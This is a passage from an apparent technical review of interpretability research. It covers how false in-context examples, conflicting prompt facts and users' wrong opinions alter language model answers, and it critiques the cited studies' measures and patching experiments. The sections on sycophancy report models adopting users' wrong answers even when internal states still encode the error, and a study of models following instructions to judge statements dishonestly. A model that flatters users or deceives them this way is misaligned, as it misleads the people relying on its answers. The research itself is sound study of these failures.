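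In Liu's extreme case, all eight examples carry the label "cat" and the model has to classify a dog. The collapse in accuracy described in the previous section depends partly on complete agreement among the labels. Qwen3-8B was right 42% of the time with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" label, and 0% with eight "cat" labels. A corrective example at the end of the prompt raised accuracy from 0% to 100%, while the same example at the beginning made no difference. A purely class-sensitive head would attend to the corrective example in either position, so the position of a label must matter at least as much as its class.

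The patching experiment that restored "dog" in Pythia-1B used the attention outputs of only three of the model's 16 layers (7, 10 and 11), each of which has eight heads. It recovered 98.4% of the lost probability (95% confidence interval 84% to 112%). Liu then tried all 560 combinations of three layers. The average combination recovered 18%, only 1.4% of combinations recovered more than 80%, and the original one ranked second. The ten best combinations all included layer 7. The original three layers also recovered 95% or more on orderings of the examples that were not used to choose the layers.

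The result for single heads is similar. Patching the best head alone recovered 16.7%, the best two 39.1% and the best four 87.6%. Patching eight heads recovered 129.8%, which overshoots the balanced result.

However, setting heads to zero didn't restore the correct answer. The probability of "dog" stayed near zero, and accuracy after balanced examples got worse. Liu concludes that the heads are sufficient but not necessary to restore the answer, and suggests that other heads compensate when some are missing.

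Compensation may not be needed to explain the difference, because patching changes the heads' outputs more than zeroing does. Suppose that the description "barks, fetches sticks" gives "dog" a lead of 1 over "cat", and that six heads copy labels from the examples. After balanced examples, each head finds the labels of other dogs and adds 1 to the lead, which becomes 7. After eight "cat" labels, each head subtracts 1, so the lead becomes −5. Patching in the balanced outputs of four heads changes each one's contribution from −1 to +1, so the lead is 1 + 4 − 2 = +3 and the model answers "dog". Zeroing the same four changes each contribution only to 0, so the lead is 1 − 2 = −1 and the model still answers "cat". Zeroing also weakens the model after balanced examples, as in Liu's results, here by reducing the lead from 7 to 3.

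Another difficulty with the comparison is that Liu chose the zeroed heads by how strongly their outputs favour "cat" over "dog", but the four patched heads by how much each one recovered. Of the two heads Liu names from the first method, only one is among the four. The claim that four heads are sufficient but not necessary would be better supported if both tests had used the same four.

### Copying from a set of labels

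Liu also replaced the labels with five meaningless words, "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb", mixed across the eight examples. Four models put 42% to 67% of their probability on the five words together, about 8% to 13% on each, and less than 0.2% on "dog". The effect should have been weaker if the models simply copied the most common label. Liu concludes that a model treats the labels it has seen as a complete list of possible answers, and that false induction heads can't explain this because there is no single label to copy.

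The experiment rules out the copying of one particular label but not copying in general, because a head that attends evenly to all the labels would produce roughly this mixture. *The Intrusion Pathway* gives some reason to expect such heads. It replaced the token that should trigger copying, changing a sequence like "A B … A" to "C B … A". Copying heads kept 7% to 26% of their usual contribution to B, compared with −1% to 4% for standard induction heads, so some copying happens without a matching cue.

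The low probability of "dog" is also weaker evidence of suppression than it seems. In a version of the task with four animals and no examples in the prompt, Liu's models gave the correct label a probability of at most 0.2%, although they ranked it above the other three animals 80% to 95% of the time. Without examples, a model spreads its probability over many possible continuations, so the probability of "dog" may already have been low before the meaningless labels were added. Testing whether the model still recognised the dog would require checking whether "dog" scored above "cat", as in the main experiment.

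Liu's appendix tests the reverse direction, with eight "dog" labels and descriptions of cats, but only at the final output of Pythia models. Accuracy was 0% in three sizes and 10% in the largest, which confirms that the collapse occurs in both directions. The appendix doesn't show that the intermediate answer is correct in both directions, so the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B may recognise dogs or may just lean towards "dog". The lens result therefore can't yet count as an override.

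Label bias may also explain some of the collapse at the output. After Liu corrected Pythia-1B's probabilities for its general lean towards one label, accuracy on dogs rose from 0% to 60%. Liu attributes the remaining 40-point shortfall to fixation, but the same model reached only 56% after balanced examples without the correction. A fair test would apply the correction to both conditions. The contribution of label bias also varies widely across tasks, since the correction raised accuracy from 0% to 100% on an arithmetic task but made no difference on a negation task.

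### When the prompt contradicts a remembered fact

A prompt can show a model a wrong pattern through false examples, or it can state a wrong fact, such as "The capital city of Germany is Moscow", and then ask about it. In the second case, the model has one answer from its training, Berlin, and another from the prompt, Moscow, and researchers have looked for the attention heads that carry each.

*Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) identifies *memory heads*, which push the output towards the remembered answer, and *in-context heads*, which push it towards the answer in the prompt. Its intervention multiplies a head's output by a constant chosen on separate examples. On 200 examples, scaling down one memory head changed more than 80% of the predictions to the answer in the prompt, and the model never produced the remembered answer. Unlike weakening a false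 induction head, weakening this head made the model less truthful.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) finds the same division with a different method. It uses gradients to estimate how sensitive the prediction is to each head, then selects the top 5% of heads for each kind of answer. The two groups bring different answers to the last token, so the paper places the conflict where their contributions combine. In terms of the earlier three-layer model, this looks more like outvoting than erasure, because both answers reach the final position and the one with the larger total determines the output.

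Heads that oppose the false answer are harder to identify from their attention. *Competition of Mechanisms* (2024) measures how much each head favours the false answer over the fact. A handful of heads strongly promote the false answer and, as expected, attend to it in the prompt. Two others strongly favour the fact but also attend mainly to the false answer. These two probably lower the score of the token they attend to, which raises the fact relative to it. If so, zeroing one of them would make the model follow the false statement more often. Because heads with identical attention patterns can have opposite effects, the label-promoting property needs its own test.

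The division into memory heads and context heads may not be stable, either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites later experiments in which heads switched roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly, and concludes that intervening on a single head may not reliably steer a model towards memory or context. The result with the single memory head could therefore hold for the prompts tested but fail on slightly different ones. The finding about the five false induction heads held up in a harder test, transferring from a toy task to most of the 14 datasets, though the effect ranged from almost nothing to a doubling of accuracy.

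*Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) notes another limitation of earlier work on these conflicts: it examined each head in isolation and so ignored how heads interact. The paper studies *contextual entrainment*, the tendency of models to raise the probability of tokens that appeared in the prompt, even when there is no conflict. It searches for a set of heads that produce the effect together. The arithmetic results suggest that searching for a set is better than examining heads individually, because no single function induction head wrote the whole false rule.

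## When a user's opinion or an instruction pushes against the truth

A user's wrong opinion can change a model's answer even when the prompt contains no false examples. A model that names Canberra when asked for the capital of Australia may name Sydney if the user adds "I think it's Sydney". Researchers call this tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy *sycophancy*. It would resemble overthinking after false examples if a middle layer favoured Canberra and later layers switched to Sydney. Some papers on sycophancy describe it this way, but their measurements mostly fit a different explanation.

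### How often models adopt a wrong opinion

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, tested seven models of about 7 billion parameters on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question that covers 57 academic subjects. One version of the prompt contained only the question. Another began with a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B", which always named a wrong option picked at random. With the opinion in the prompt, the models chose the user's option on 63.7% of questions on average, and the rates for individual models ranged from 46.6% to 95.1%.

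The 63.7% includes questions that the models couldn't have answered anyway. On those questions, a model that guesses at random agrees with the user 25% of the time, and a model that defers to the user isn't giving up a correct answer. The figure shows how easily opinions sway these models, but it overstates how often an opinion overrides knowledge. That can be measured only on questions that a model answers correctly without the opinion.

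Users' claimed expertise had little effect on agreement, which differed by at most 4.4 points within any model between self-described beginners, intermediates and experts. Grammatical person had a larger effect, with "I believe" producing 13.6 points more agreement on average than "they believe".

Joswin and colleagues did find a strong effect of authority in their medical questions. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy dropped to 15% after a wrong hint from a "Board-Certified Physician", but fell much less when the same hint came from a first-year medical student. They offer several reasons why their result differs from that of the MMLU experiment. The MMLU personas described skills rather than official positions, and often had nothing to do with the question. For example, a junior in machine learning might give an opinion on school biology. Their own hints also came from a third person rather than the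 user, but this can't explain much on its own, since third-person opinions had less influence than the user's own on MMLU.

### A score that hides the strength of a preference

To find the layers at which an opinion takes effect, Wang and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer and converted the logits of the four options into a *decision score*:

decision score of x = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

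(The original adds a tiny constant to the denominator to prevent division by zero.) The leading option always scores 1 and the last one always scores 0. Here are invented logits for one question at two layers, with probabilities that treat the four options as the whole vocabulary:

| Option | Logit, layer 12 | Decision score | Probability | Logit, layer 30 | Decision score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
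| Canberra | 1.04 | 1 | 25.6% | 12 | 1 | 98.1% |
| Melbourne | 1.02 | 0.5 | 25.1% | 8 | 0.5 | 1.8% |
| Sydney | 1.00 | 0 | 24.6% | 4 | 0 | under 0.1% |
| Perth | 1.00 | 0 | 24.6% | 4 | 0 | under 0.1% |

The decision scores are identical at layers 12 and 30, even though the model gives the answers almost equal probability at layer 12 and gives Canberra nearly all of it at layer 30. Melbourne, for example, scores (1.02 − 1.00) / (1.04 − 1.00) = 0.5 at layer 12 and (8 − 4) / (12 − 4) = 0.5 at layer 30.

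The score can also change when the logits of the correct answer and the user's answer stay the same. Suppose Sydney has a logit of 6, Canberra 5, and the other two options 4 each, so Canberra scores 0.5. If only Perth's logit then drops to 0, Canberra's score rises to 5/6, or about 0.83, although it is still 1 behind Sydney.

The difference between two logits avoids both problems. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) subtracts the logit of the sycophantic answer from that of the unbiased answer at every layer, using a tuned lens trained for each model to read both.

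### Where the paths part

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the decision scores were similar with and without the opinion up to about layer 10 of 32, then diverged around layers 16 to 19, a relative depth of 0.50 to 0.59. The correct answer's score rose without the opinion, but the user's option pulled ahead when the opinion was included. Wang and colleagues put the turning point at about layer 19. In Qwen2.5-7B, the shift came at layer 22.

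They add that with the opinion in the prompt, the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer". This contradicts their paper's title, since without such a preference there is nothing to override. Their description is closer to the case where the user's remark keeps the correct answer from forming.

The decision score is weak evidence for that description, though, because it can't show whether a preference is strong. An average over many questions could also hide cases where the correct answer led for a few layers.

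Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, tested the same Llama model with a better measure and a more suitable set of questions. They used MMLU questions on science, medicine and engineering, and kept only those that the model answered correctly on its own but wrongly after being given an opinion. They also swapped which letter went with which option text, and dropped any question on which the model's answer didn't follow the swap, since it might have remembered the letter without reading the options. They computed the lens's probabilities over the four answers instead of a decision score, because probabilities preserve the strength of a preference.

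All four answers stayed near 25% until layer 16. After that, the correct answer rose sharply in the runs without an opinion, and the user's answer did in the runs with one. In the runs with an opinion, the correct answer was never ahead on average before the user's answer rose. This supports what Wang and colleagues wrote about the missing preference and is evidence against an override at the last token.

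The correct answer may still exist elsewhere in the network. Joswin and colleagues put their hint after the question and the options, so the states at those positions are exactly the same with and without the hint, including whatever the model worked out there. The hint can change only what later positions collect. Wang and colleagues put the opinion before the question, where it can affect how the model reads every option. Joswin and colleagues still found that the hinted answer overtook the correct one in Llama-3.1-8B at layer 17, close to the depth in the other two studies. This happened much later in the other models they tested, at layer 28 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B and layer 29 of 36 in Qwen3-8B.

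### What patching shows about the opinion's arrival

Wang and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the lens's output distributions with and without the opinion. It stayed close to zero through the early and middle layers and rose sharply only near the end, peaking at around layer 23 for Llama, according to their text. They conclude that sycophancy has two stages, a shift in preference followed by a deeper change in the model's internal state. But a single gradual change could produce the same delay, because the decision score changes as soon as a new answer is ahead by any amount, while the KL divergence barely moves until the probabilities change substantially.

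The patching experiment used the layer with the highest divergence, now reported as layer 32 for Llama and layer 27 for Qwen. Copying the state from the run without the user's opinion into the run with it lowered Llama's agreement by 36%. The reverse patch raised agreement to 47% on prompts that contained no opinion.

Layer 32 is Llama's last, so a patch there always transfers the other run's answer. The 47% is consistent with this, since Llama agreed with 46% to 49% of the wrong opinions from users who described their level of expertise. The patch confirms that the opinion has changed the state by the last layer, but it doesn't show where the change happened.

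Chen and colleagues patched the last token's state at every layer. Patching can change an answer simply by carrying over the letter that the other run chose, so as a control they built a third prompt with no opinion, in which the correct answer and a wrong one swap letters. If the correct answer, Helium, moves from D to B, a model that reads the options correctly changes its answer from D to B, just as a sycophantic model does when the user suggests B.

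Copying states from the plain run into the run with exchanged letters had almost no effect before layer 17 and a large effect from there on. Copying them into the run with the opinion began to restore the correct answer at about layer 12. So between layers 12 and 16, the last token's state already contains something that steers the model towards the user's option, though the logit lens can't read it. Chen and colleagues call this step *opinion registration* and the later one *answer retrieval*. On this account, the model registers the opinion before it retrieves an answer, and the opinion changes which answer it retrieves, so there is no correct answer for later layers to override.

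Patching single heads showed the same division between earlier and later layers. Heads from layer 17 onwards had similar effects in both comparisons (correlation 0.85), which suggests that they fetch whichever answer the model will give. Among earlier heads, the effects were only weakly correlated (0.26), and a few heads mattered only when the prompt contained an opinion. Ablating a small set of these *opinion heads* removed most of the sycophancy in Llama and barely affected accuracy on plain questions. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, the signal was spread over more heads.

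These heads differ from the false induction heads that copy wrong labels from examples. Chen and colleagues replaced the letter of the user's favored option with a description that shared no words with the option, such as "the lightest and most abundant element" for hydrogen. Eight of the ten most important early heads stayed the same. The opinion heads also scored low on the standard tests for induction heads.

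When the user only asked "Are you sure?", four of the ten most important heads were the same as with a stated opinion. Several of the other six encoded the model's original, correct answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress it. The model had clearly formed the correct answer, since it had given that answer in its first reply. But the conflict is between two turns of a conversation, so it provides little evidence about whether the answer forms again in the middle layers and then disappears.

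An instruction to lie also takes effect in the middle of the network. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* told models to be dishonest and judge statements incorrectly. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% to 10%, but Mistral-7B's fell only from 96% to 92%.

The paper compared the states under honest and dishonest instructions with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. The two sets of features diverged sharply between layers 10 and 16 in Llama. The difference was largest halfway through both models, at layer 16 of 32 in Llama and layer 21 of 42 in Gemma-2-9B. The comparison averages over whole datasets of true and false statements, so it mostly detects the instruction, not a change in how the model represents any one statement. The paper doesn't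 include interventions to test which of these changes cause the lie.

### Do models register that the user is wrong?

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, argues that a model detects the user's error but other components still produce the agreement. The prompts have the form "I believe the answer to 'q' is w. Am I correct?", where q is a trivia question and w is a right or wrong answer. Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much each head's average output at the last token differed between right and wrong opinions. A separate ranking used prompts about different facts that asked whether a statement was true or false.

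Of the 208 heads in Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 were the same in the two rankings, compared with about one expected by chance. Across twelve models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the rankings shared 40% to 87% of their top heads. When Pandey set the outputs of the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B to zero, agreement with wrong users rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on factual judgements went from 69% to 70%. Pandey concludes that these heads control deference rather than knowledge.

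That conclusion seems too strong. If the 69% comes from the true-or-false prompts, as the paper's description suggests, guessing would score 50%, so accuracy had little room to fall. Qwen3-8B scored 50% before and after the ablation, so its unchanged score is not evidence that any knowledge survived.

A bias towards "yes" could also explain the rise in agreement. Pandey found that in Gemma the direction shared by the two tasks favours words such as "neither" and "nothing" at one end and "yup" and "agreed" at the other. If the heads usually push towards "no", silencing them would make the model say "yes" to users whether they are right or wrong. Reporting agreement with users who are right, before and after silencing the heads, would show whether the heads respond specifically to errors.

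Removing the shared heads doesn't raise agreement in every model. According to an appendix, zeroing them in Qwen3-8B lowered agreement by 61 points. In Gemma-2-2B, where removing them does raise agreement, Pandey also ablated every attention head and then restored only the shared ones. Restoring two of them brought agreement back to its usual level. Since adding these heads to a model with no others also raises agreement, their role can't be simply to resist the user.

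The claim that a model detects the error but agrees anyway also requires the error signal to be present when it agrees. Gemma disagreed with wrong users most of the time, and the head ranking pools all its replies, so the signal could come mainly from the cases where it disagreed. Qwen3-8B provides better evidence because it agreed with every wrong user in the test set. A probe trained to tell wrong opinions from right ones in that model could still tell false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85, so the model's state evidently held information about the error that its replies did not reflect.

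Chen and colleagues argue that Pandey's method finds heads that respond to whether an opinion is correct, rather than heads that carry the opinion. This may reconcile the two studies, which also gave the models different tasks. "Am I correct?" requires the model to judge a statement already in the prompt, and many experiments have found that a statement's truth can be read from middle layers. MMLU requires the model to produce an answer. A model could register that "Sydney" is wrong when asked to check it, yet fail to retrieve "Canberra" when a user's opinion steers it toward another answer.

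Training can reduce a model's agreement with wrong users without removing the signal. Pandey trained Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-2B to correct wrong users, which lowered agreement from 28% to 2% in Mistral and from 52% to 28% in Gemma. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts still separated true from false statements about as well as before, with AUROC changes of 0.008 and 0.026. This suggests that the training mostly changed how these two small models use the information.

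### Does the pattern depend on model size?

Pandey also looked for the override itself in three models, using the logit lens on 200 pairs of prompts per model. At each layer, Pandey measured the log-odds between the two possible replies, then took the difference between the average for trials in which the model resisted the wrong user and the average for trials in which it agreed. Pandey takes a larger gap in a middle layer than at the end to mean that later layers override a correct verdict.

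| Model | Layers | Largest gap | Layer of largest gap | Final gap | Excess over the final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 20.12 | 19 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 6.60 | 30 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80 | 1.86 | 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

Pandey concludes that small models have a distinct override in the middle of the network, but that at 70 billion parameters the override is made up of many small contributions.

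But the gap compares two groups of trials, and it doesn't show which reply the lens favours in either group. Suppose that positive numbers favour disagreeing with the user and negative ones favour agreeing:

| Invented case | Middle layer: resisted | Middle layer: agreed | Gap | Final layer: resisted | Final layer: agreed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later layers override a correct verdict | +5 | +5 | 0 | +5 | −5 | 10 |
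| The model leans towards agreeing throughout | +10 | −10 | 20 | +5 | −4 | 9 |

With an override, the gap between the two groups doesn't peak in the middle layers, because the groups look alike until the late layers separate them. The case without an override has numbers much like Gemma's. On this reading, the steadily growing gap in Llama-3.1-70B would fit an override better than Gemma's curve does.

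Pandey describes the odds of "the model's answer-token" against its opposite, which leaves some doubt about the sign. If the sign follows the model's final reply, the overridden case would have a gap of 10 in the middle and 0 at the end, and a mid-layer peak would be the right thing to look for. Plotting the trials where the model agreed separately would settle this, because an override would appear as a curve that first favours disagreement and then crosses over to agreement.

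Even with a perfect measure, comparing these three models couldn't show that size is responsible for the excess. They come from Google, Mistral AI and Meta, and also differ in training data, architecture and depth. If the excess had nothing to do with size, sorting three models from largest excess to smallest would still put them in order of size one time in six.

Another possible explanation is that the missing peak at 70 billion parameters is a feature of the Llama family. Chen and colleagues measured Llama-3.1-8B, which is about as large as Mistral-7B, but the lens didn't show an early lead for the correct answer there either. They used different prompts and a different measure, so this isn't a direct comparison.

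Other evidence also suggests that sycophancy is more spread out in the largest models. Replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads in Llama-3.1-70B with their averages changed agreement by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Removing the sycophancy direction from the residual stream, which affects everything the heads write along it, raised agreement by 10.5 points. Pandey attributes the difference to backup components, which is plausible, but 57 of 5,120 heads is also a much smaller share than the 13 of 208 in Gemma-2-2B.

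Post-training greatly changes how often a model agrees with wrong users. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but newer post-training, and it agreed with wrong users 3.5% of the time instead of 39%. Removing the sycophancy direction raised agreement by 27 points in the newer model, compared with 10.5 in the older one. Pandey takes this as a sign that the error signal became easier to reach. Part of the larger rise may come from the lower starting point, since agreement after the removal was still lower in the newer model, at about 30% compared with about 50%.

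A fair test of size would compare models within one family. Pandey's other experiments cover Gemma-2 at 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Llama-3.1 at 8 and 70 billion. Plotting the same lens curves for these five models would show whether the mid-layer peak shrinks with size within each family or only across families.

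## Correct answers lost without any misleading prompt

Language models also give wrong answers to plain questions, even when the prompt contains no false examples or user opinions. Late layers could cause these errors too, if a middle layer favours the right answer and the last layers reverse it. Several studies describe errors that fit this pattern, but such errors are a minority wherever researchers have counted them.

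### Counting the letters in a word

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy et al., 2026) tested twelve models on prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is". The models were base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The correct answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often across the 10,000 prompts, so guessing would score 33%, and the models did little better. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1". Llama's answers were spread almost evenly over the possible counts.

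The correct count was still decodable. For each letter, the team trained a linear probe at every layer, with no words shared between the training and test sets. At the word's last token, the probes were more than 80% accurate at most layers in all the models. At the end of the prompt, where the model has to produce the number, accuracy in Qwen2.5-3B stayed below 80%, so some of the information seems to be lost between the two positions.

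These accuracies are a little hard to interpret. The probes distinguished only counts for which the team found 1,000 words, so for a letter that rarely occurs twice in a word, guessing could be right 50% of the time. Words with three e's are also longer than words with none, and a probe can use length to predict the count. Length alone is unlikely to give 80% accuracy, but a classifier trained only on spelling would have been a useful comparison.

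To find where models lose the correct count, Datta and colleagues applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that a model had answered wrongly. At each layer, they subtracted the probability of the correct count from that of the model's eventual answer. This gap grew towards the end of the network. The final layer raised the probability of the model's habitual answer by about 30 points in Qwen2.5-3B and 7 points in Llama-3.2-3B. In Qwen, they attribute 4 points of suppression to the second-to-last layer's MLP block, 9 to the last layer's attention and 8 to its MLP block. In Llama, they attribute nearly all of the suppression, 7.5 points, to the last MLP block. They use the term *negative circuits* for components that suppress a correct answer the model has already computed.

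The gap can grow without any such push. Suppose the right count is 2 and the model answers "1":

| | Probability of "1" | Probability of "2" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-last layer | 2% | 1% | 1 point |
| Output | 60% | 30% | 30 points |

The correct count, "2", becomes thirty times as likely between the two layers. "1" is twice as likely as "2" at both layers, so the difference between their logits stays the same, but the probability of "1" minus that of "2" grows by 29 points. The correct count led only if this gap was negative at some layer, and the averages don't establish that.

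The researchers also scored only wrong answers, which can make a constant bias towards one label look like an override. A model that nearly always answers "1" probably has late components that favour "1" on every prompt, including the third of prompts where 1 is right. Garcia's experiments on counting words suggest that the count may instead lie in directions that have little effect through the output matrix, so it never competes with "1".

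The interventions leave it unclear whether late components suppress correct counts. Datta and colleagues patched states between prompts with different counts, for example from "The number of a's in apple is" into "The number of p's in apple is". No attention layer had a strong or consistent effect, and the effects they found were mostly below 5% and scattered over many layers. One late head in Qwen2.5-3B had a recovery ratio of about −0.10 to −0.15. This fits suppression, but the patches mainly trace how information about the word and the letter travels. The team did not try to repair the errors, so the study doesn't show how many miscounts would disappear without the late components.

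### Why the share matters

Suppose a model answers 400 of 1,000 questions wrongly, and in 20 of those errors the right answer ranked highest at layer 20. Those 20 cases are only 5% of the errors, however dramatic their plots look, so bypassing the late layers could fix at most 5% of them. It would also make some correct answers wrong, because late layers sometimes replace a wrong answer with the right one.

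The top-ranked answer often changes between layers anyway. When Gupta and colleagues tested Pythia-6.9B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, the top-ranked option kept switching, with some preference for option A in the middle layers. A constant preference like this is enough to produce a few "lost" correct answers.

### Known facts, asked in different words

A useful count of lost answers should cover errors on facts that the model can recall. *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts* (Jiang, Qi and colleagues, 2024) found such errors by asking Llama-2-7B-chat for the same fact in up to four ways. The model correctly completed "The expertise of Isaac Barrow is in the field of" with mathematics, but its completion of "What is Isaac Barrow's professional field? It is" included "not clear from the provided biographical information". In a sample of about 200 errors,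 just over half named a wrong person, place or thing, and the rest were non-committal or irrelevant.

For each relation, such as a country's capital, the researchers used the logit lens to find how often a token ranked first at each layer before the output. They took the highest of these frequencies and averaged it over the relations:

| Token | Ranked first at the best layer | Among the top five at the best layer |
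|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, when the model answers correctly | 77.6% | 93.2% |
| Correct answer, when the model answers wrongly | 31.3% | 56.7% |
| Wrong answer, when the model answers wrongly | 68.0% | 92.7% |

In about 31% of the errors, the correct token ranked first partway through the layers, but the model still answered wrong. In the other 69%, the correct token didn't rank first at the best layer. Jiang and colleagues conclude that most of the errors come from a failure to retrieve the fact. In the Barrow example, both the logit lens and the tuned lens showed a low probability for "mathematics" at every layer under the failing wording.

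The 31% could be too low for two reasons. The correct token may take the lead at different layers for different prompts, but the calculation uses one layer per relation. The lens also misses some leads, since it ranks the correct token first in only 78% of the cases where the model goes on to answer correctly. If it misses the same proportion among the errors, the share rises to 31.3 / 77.6, or about 40%.

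The estimate could also be too high. If a middle layer ranks "French" first for every question about someone's native language, it will be right about some of the people the model finally gets wrong. A wrong answer may also begin with the same token as the right one, as New Orleans and New York do, in which case the right answer's first token still ranks first at the final layer. A check against other plausible answers would help with the first problem, but the study doesn't include one.

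When the correct token does fall back, late MLP blocks seem to contribute most. Jiang and colleagues projected each component's output onto the vocabulary and found that in failed recalls the last MLP blocks lowered the correct token's score and raised the wrong one's, while attention mattered less. The pattern was the opposite in GPT-J after false examples, where late attention caused nearly all of the decline. This difference makes sense if the model has to copy false examples from the prompt, which only attention can do, while a plain question contains nothing wrong to copy.

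Under the tuned lens, correct answers usually jumped in probability around layer 20 of 32, whereas wrong answers tended to be weakly present from the early layers and never jumped. A simple classifier trained on these probability curves distinguished right answers from wrong ones with 82% to 88% accuracy in four models, without being given the correct answer.

### Where the two wordings part

Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, also compared wordings. They looked for PopQA questions that a model got right in one prompt format and wrong in another, and found 18 to 45 such cases in each of eight models of up to 8 billion parameters. They then copied the internal state at the last position, three quarters of the way through the network, from the successful run into the failing one.

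Copying the state from a successful run on the same question restored the correct first token in 56% to 89% of cases, compared with at most 12% when the successful run was on a different question. The remaining layers still had access to the whole failing prompt, yet they mostly produced the right answer when they started from a good state. In most of these pairs, the damage therefore probably began before the last quarter of the network. The experiment doesn't rule out late losses, since the result would be the same if the correct answer had a weak lead that the late layers reversed, but it makes them a less likely origin of the failures.

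### A count over 3,170 failures

Ruscio and Thompson also measured how often the correct answer is readable partway through the layers when the model fails. They gave each of the eight models 500 PopQA questions, with three correct examples in the prompt. They counted a failure when the first token of the correct answer did not score highest among tokens containing letters or digits. They did not restrict this test to facts the models know, and the models answered only 14% to 28% of the questions correctly.

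Their definition of "readable" guards against the "French" problem by requiring the correct token's best score between relative depths 0.4 and 0.9 to beat the best score of every decoy. They use up to eight decoys, taken from the answers to other questions about the same relation. With the logit lens, the correct answer was readable in 23% to 42% of failures, depending on the model, and in about 1,000 of 3,170 (32%) across all eight models.

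Some of these are luck. A token that is no better than its eight decoys still comes first in one case out of nine, or 11%, which fits the 10% to 15% that a probe trained on random labels achieved. If a share r of the failures is really readable and the rest pass by luck, then

r + (1 − r)/9 = 0.32

which gives r ≈ 0.23. The choice of readout matters as well. A version of the tuned lens and a trained probe gave similar overall rates but partly picked out different questions, and all three readouts agreed on only 10% to 16% of a model's failures.

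Even a readable answer may never have led, because the token that finally won may not be among the decoys and could have been ahead all along. The true share of late losses for these mostly obscure facts is therefore likely to be below a quarter. That is lower than in Jiang and colleagues' study, as expected when many of the facts are missing from the model.

Further experiments suggest that the correct answer is usually weak, not just beaten by an unusually strong rival. Ruscio and Thompson edited the final state so that its component along the correct token's row in the output matrix matched the median among the model's successes. The correct token then ranked first in 83% to 92% of failures. Reducing the winning rival to the level typical of rivals in successful runs put the correct token first in only 3% to 8%. Because the first edit uses the right answer, it would work even on a model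 that had never been trained on the fact, so it doesn't show that the knowledge was there. Readable failures recovered 7 to 16 percentage points less often than unreadable ones that started equally far behind. Only 31% to 38% of the edited failures ended in the complete correct name.

Common software returns the last hidden state with the final normalisation already applied, but the code for an earlier version of the paper applied it again. The reconstructed top token then matched the model's real one in as few as 16% of cases, compared with 96% to 100% after the correction. This kind of mistake distorts only the last reading, so it can make a model appear to lose its answer in the final layer.

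### Facts never retrieved, and the wrong attribute selected

The errors that aren't late losses have ordinary causes. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two. In *enrichment* errors, the early and middle MLP blocks fail to retrieve the needed fact about the subject. In *extraction* errors, they retrieve it, but later attention heads don't select it from the subject's other attributes. A model that answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital may have nothing linking Australia to Canberra, or it may have retrieved both cities and selected the wrong one.

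| Cause | Correct token at the last position | Other signs |
|---|---|---|
| Fact never retrieved | Low at every layer | Also low in the MLP outputs at the subject; restoring the early MLP outputs helps |
| Wrong attribute selected | May rise, but never leads | High in the MLP outputs at the subject; restoring the upper attention outputs helps |
| Late loss | Leads for some layers, then falls behind | Removing or restoring late components brings it back |
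| Fixed habit, such as always answering "1" | Overtaken by the same token on every question | The late layers help whenever that token is correct |

Yu and colleagues sorted the errors of three models by whether the MLP outputs at the subject's last token ever placed the correct answer in the top 1% of the vocabulary. Errors where they did are called extraction errors, and the rest are called enrichment errors. Extraction errors made up 78% of Llama-2's 25,478 errors, 70% of Pythia-6.9B's and 33% of GPT-J's.

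An answer can be in the top 1% at the subject and never lead at the position where the model replies, so the 78% is not a share of late losses. The top-1% threshold is also easy to pass. Llama-2 has 32 layers, and a random token with an independent 1% chance at each would pass at least once 28% of the time (1 − 0.99³²). Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which lowers this figure, but a plausible answer such as a well-known city is more likely to pass than a random token.

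The two groups behave differently, which suggests the split isn't arbitrary. Yu and colleagues added random noise to the subject's embedding and checked whether the model came to prefer the true answer. Averaged over the three models, it did so after 55% of the disturbances for extraction errors and 14% for enrichment errors. In extraction errors, the wrong answer also tended to be more closely associated with the subject than the right one, as Sydney plausibly is with Australia.

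## Are intermediate layers more truthful than the output?

On plain questions, right answers that lead in a middle layer and then lose account for only a minority of a model's errors. But people who call intermediate layers "more truthful" than the output often mean something else. The claim has at least three versions, and each needs its own evidence:

- *The lens claim*: if the model stopped at a middle layer, its answers would be right more often.
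- *The probe claim*: a probe trained on intermediate states separates right answers from wrong ones better than the model's output probabilities do.
- *The survival claim*: when something makes the output false, a probe can still read the truth from intermediate states.

One version of this claim can be true even if the others are false. In Garcia's counting experiments, for example, a linear probe recovered the right number from states on which the logit lens usually failed.

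### The answer at a middle layer

The lens claim does best on prompts with false examples. Stopping GPT-J at layer 16 of 28 raised calibrated accuracy by 10.3 points after false examples and lowered it by 1.5 points after correct ones. Suppose that a share f of all prompts contains false examples and the rest contain correct ones. Stopping early then helps overall only if

10.3 × f > 1.5 × (1 − f)

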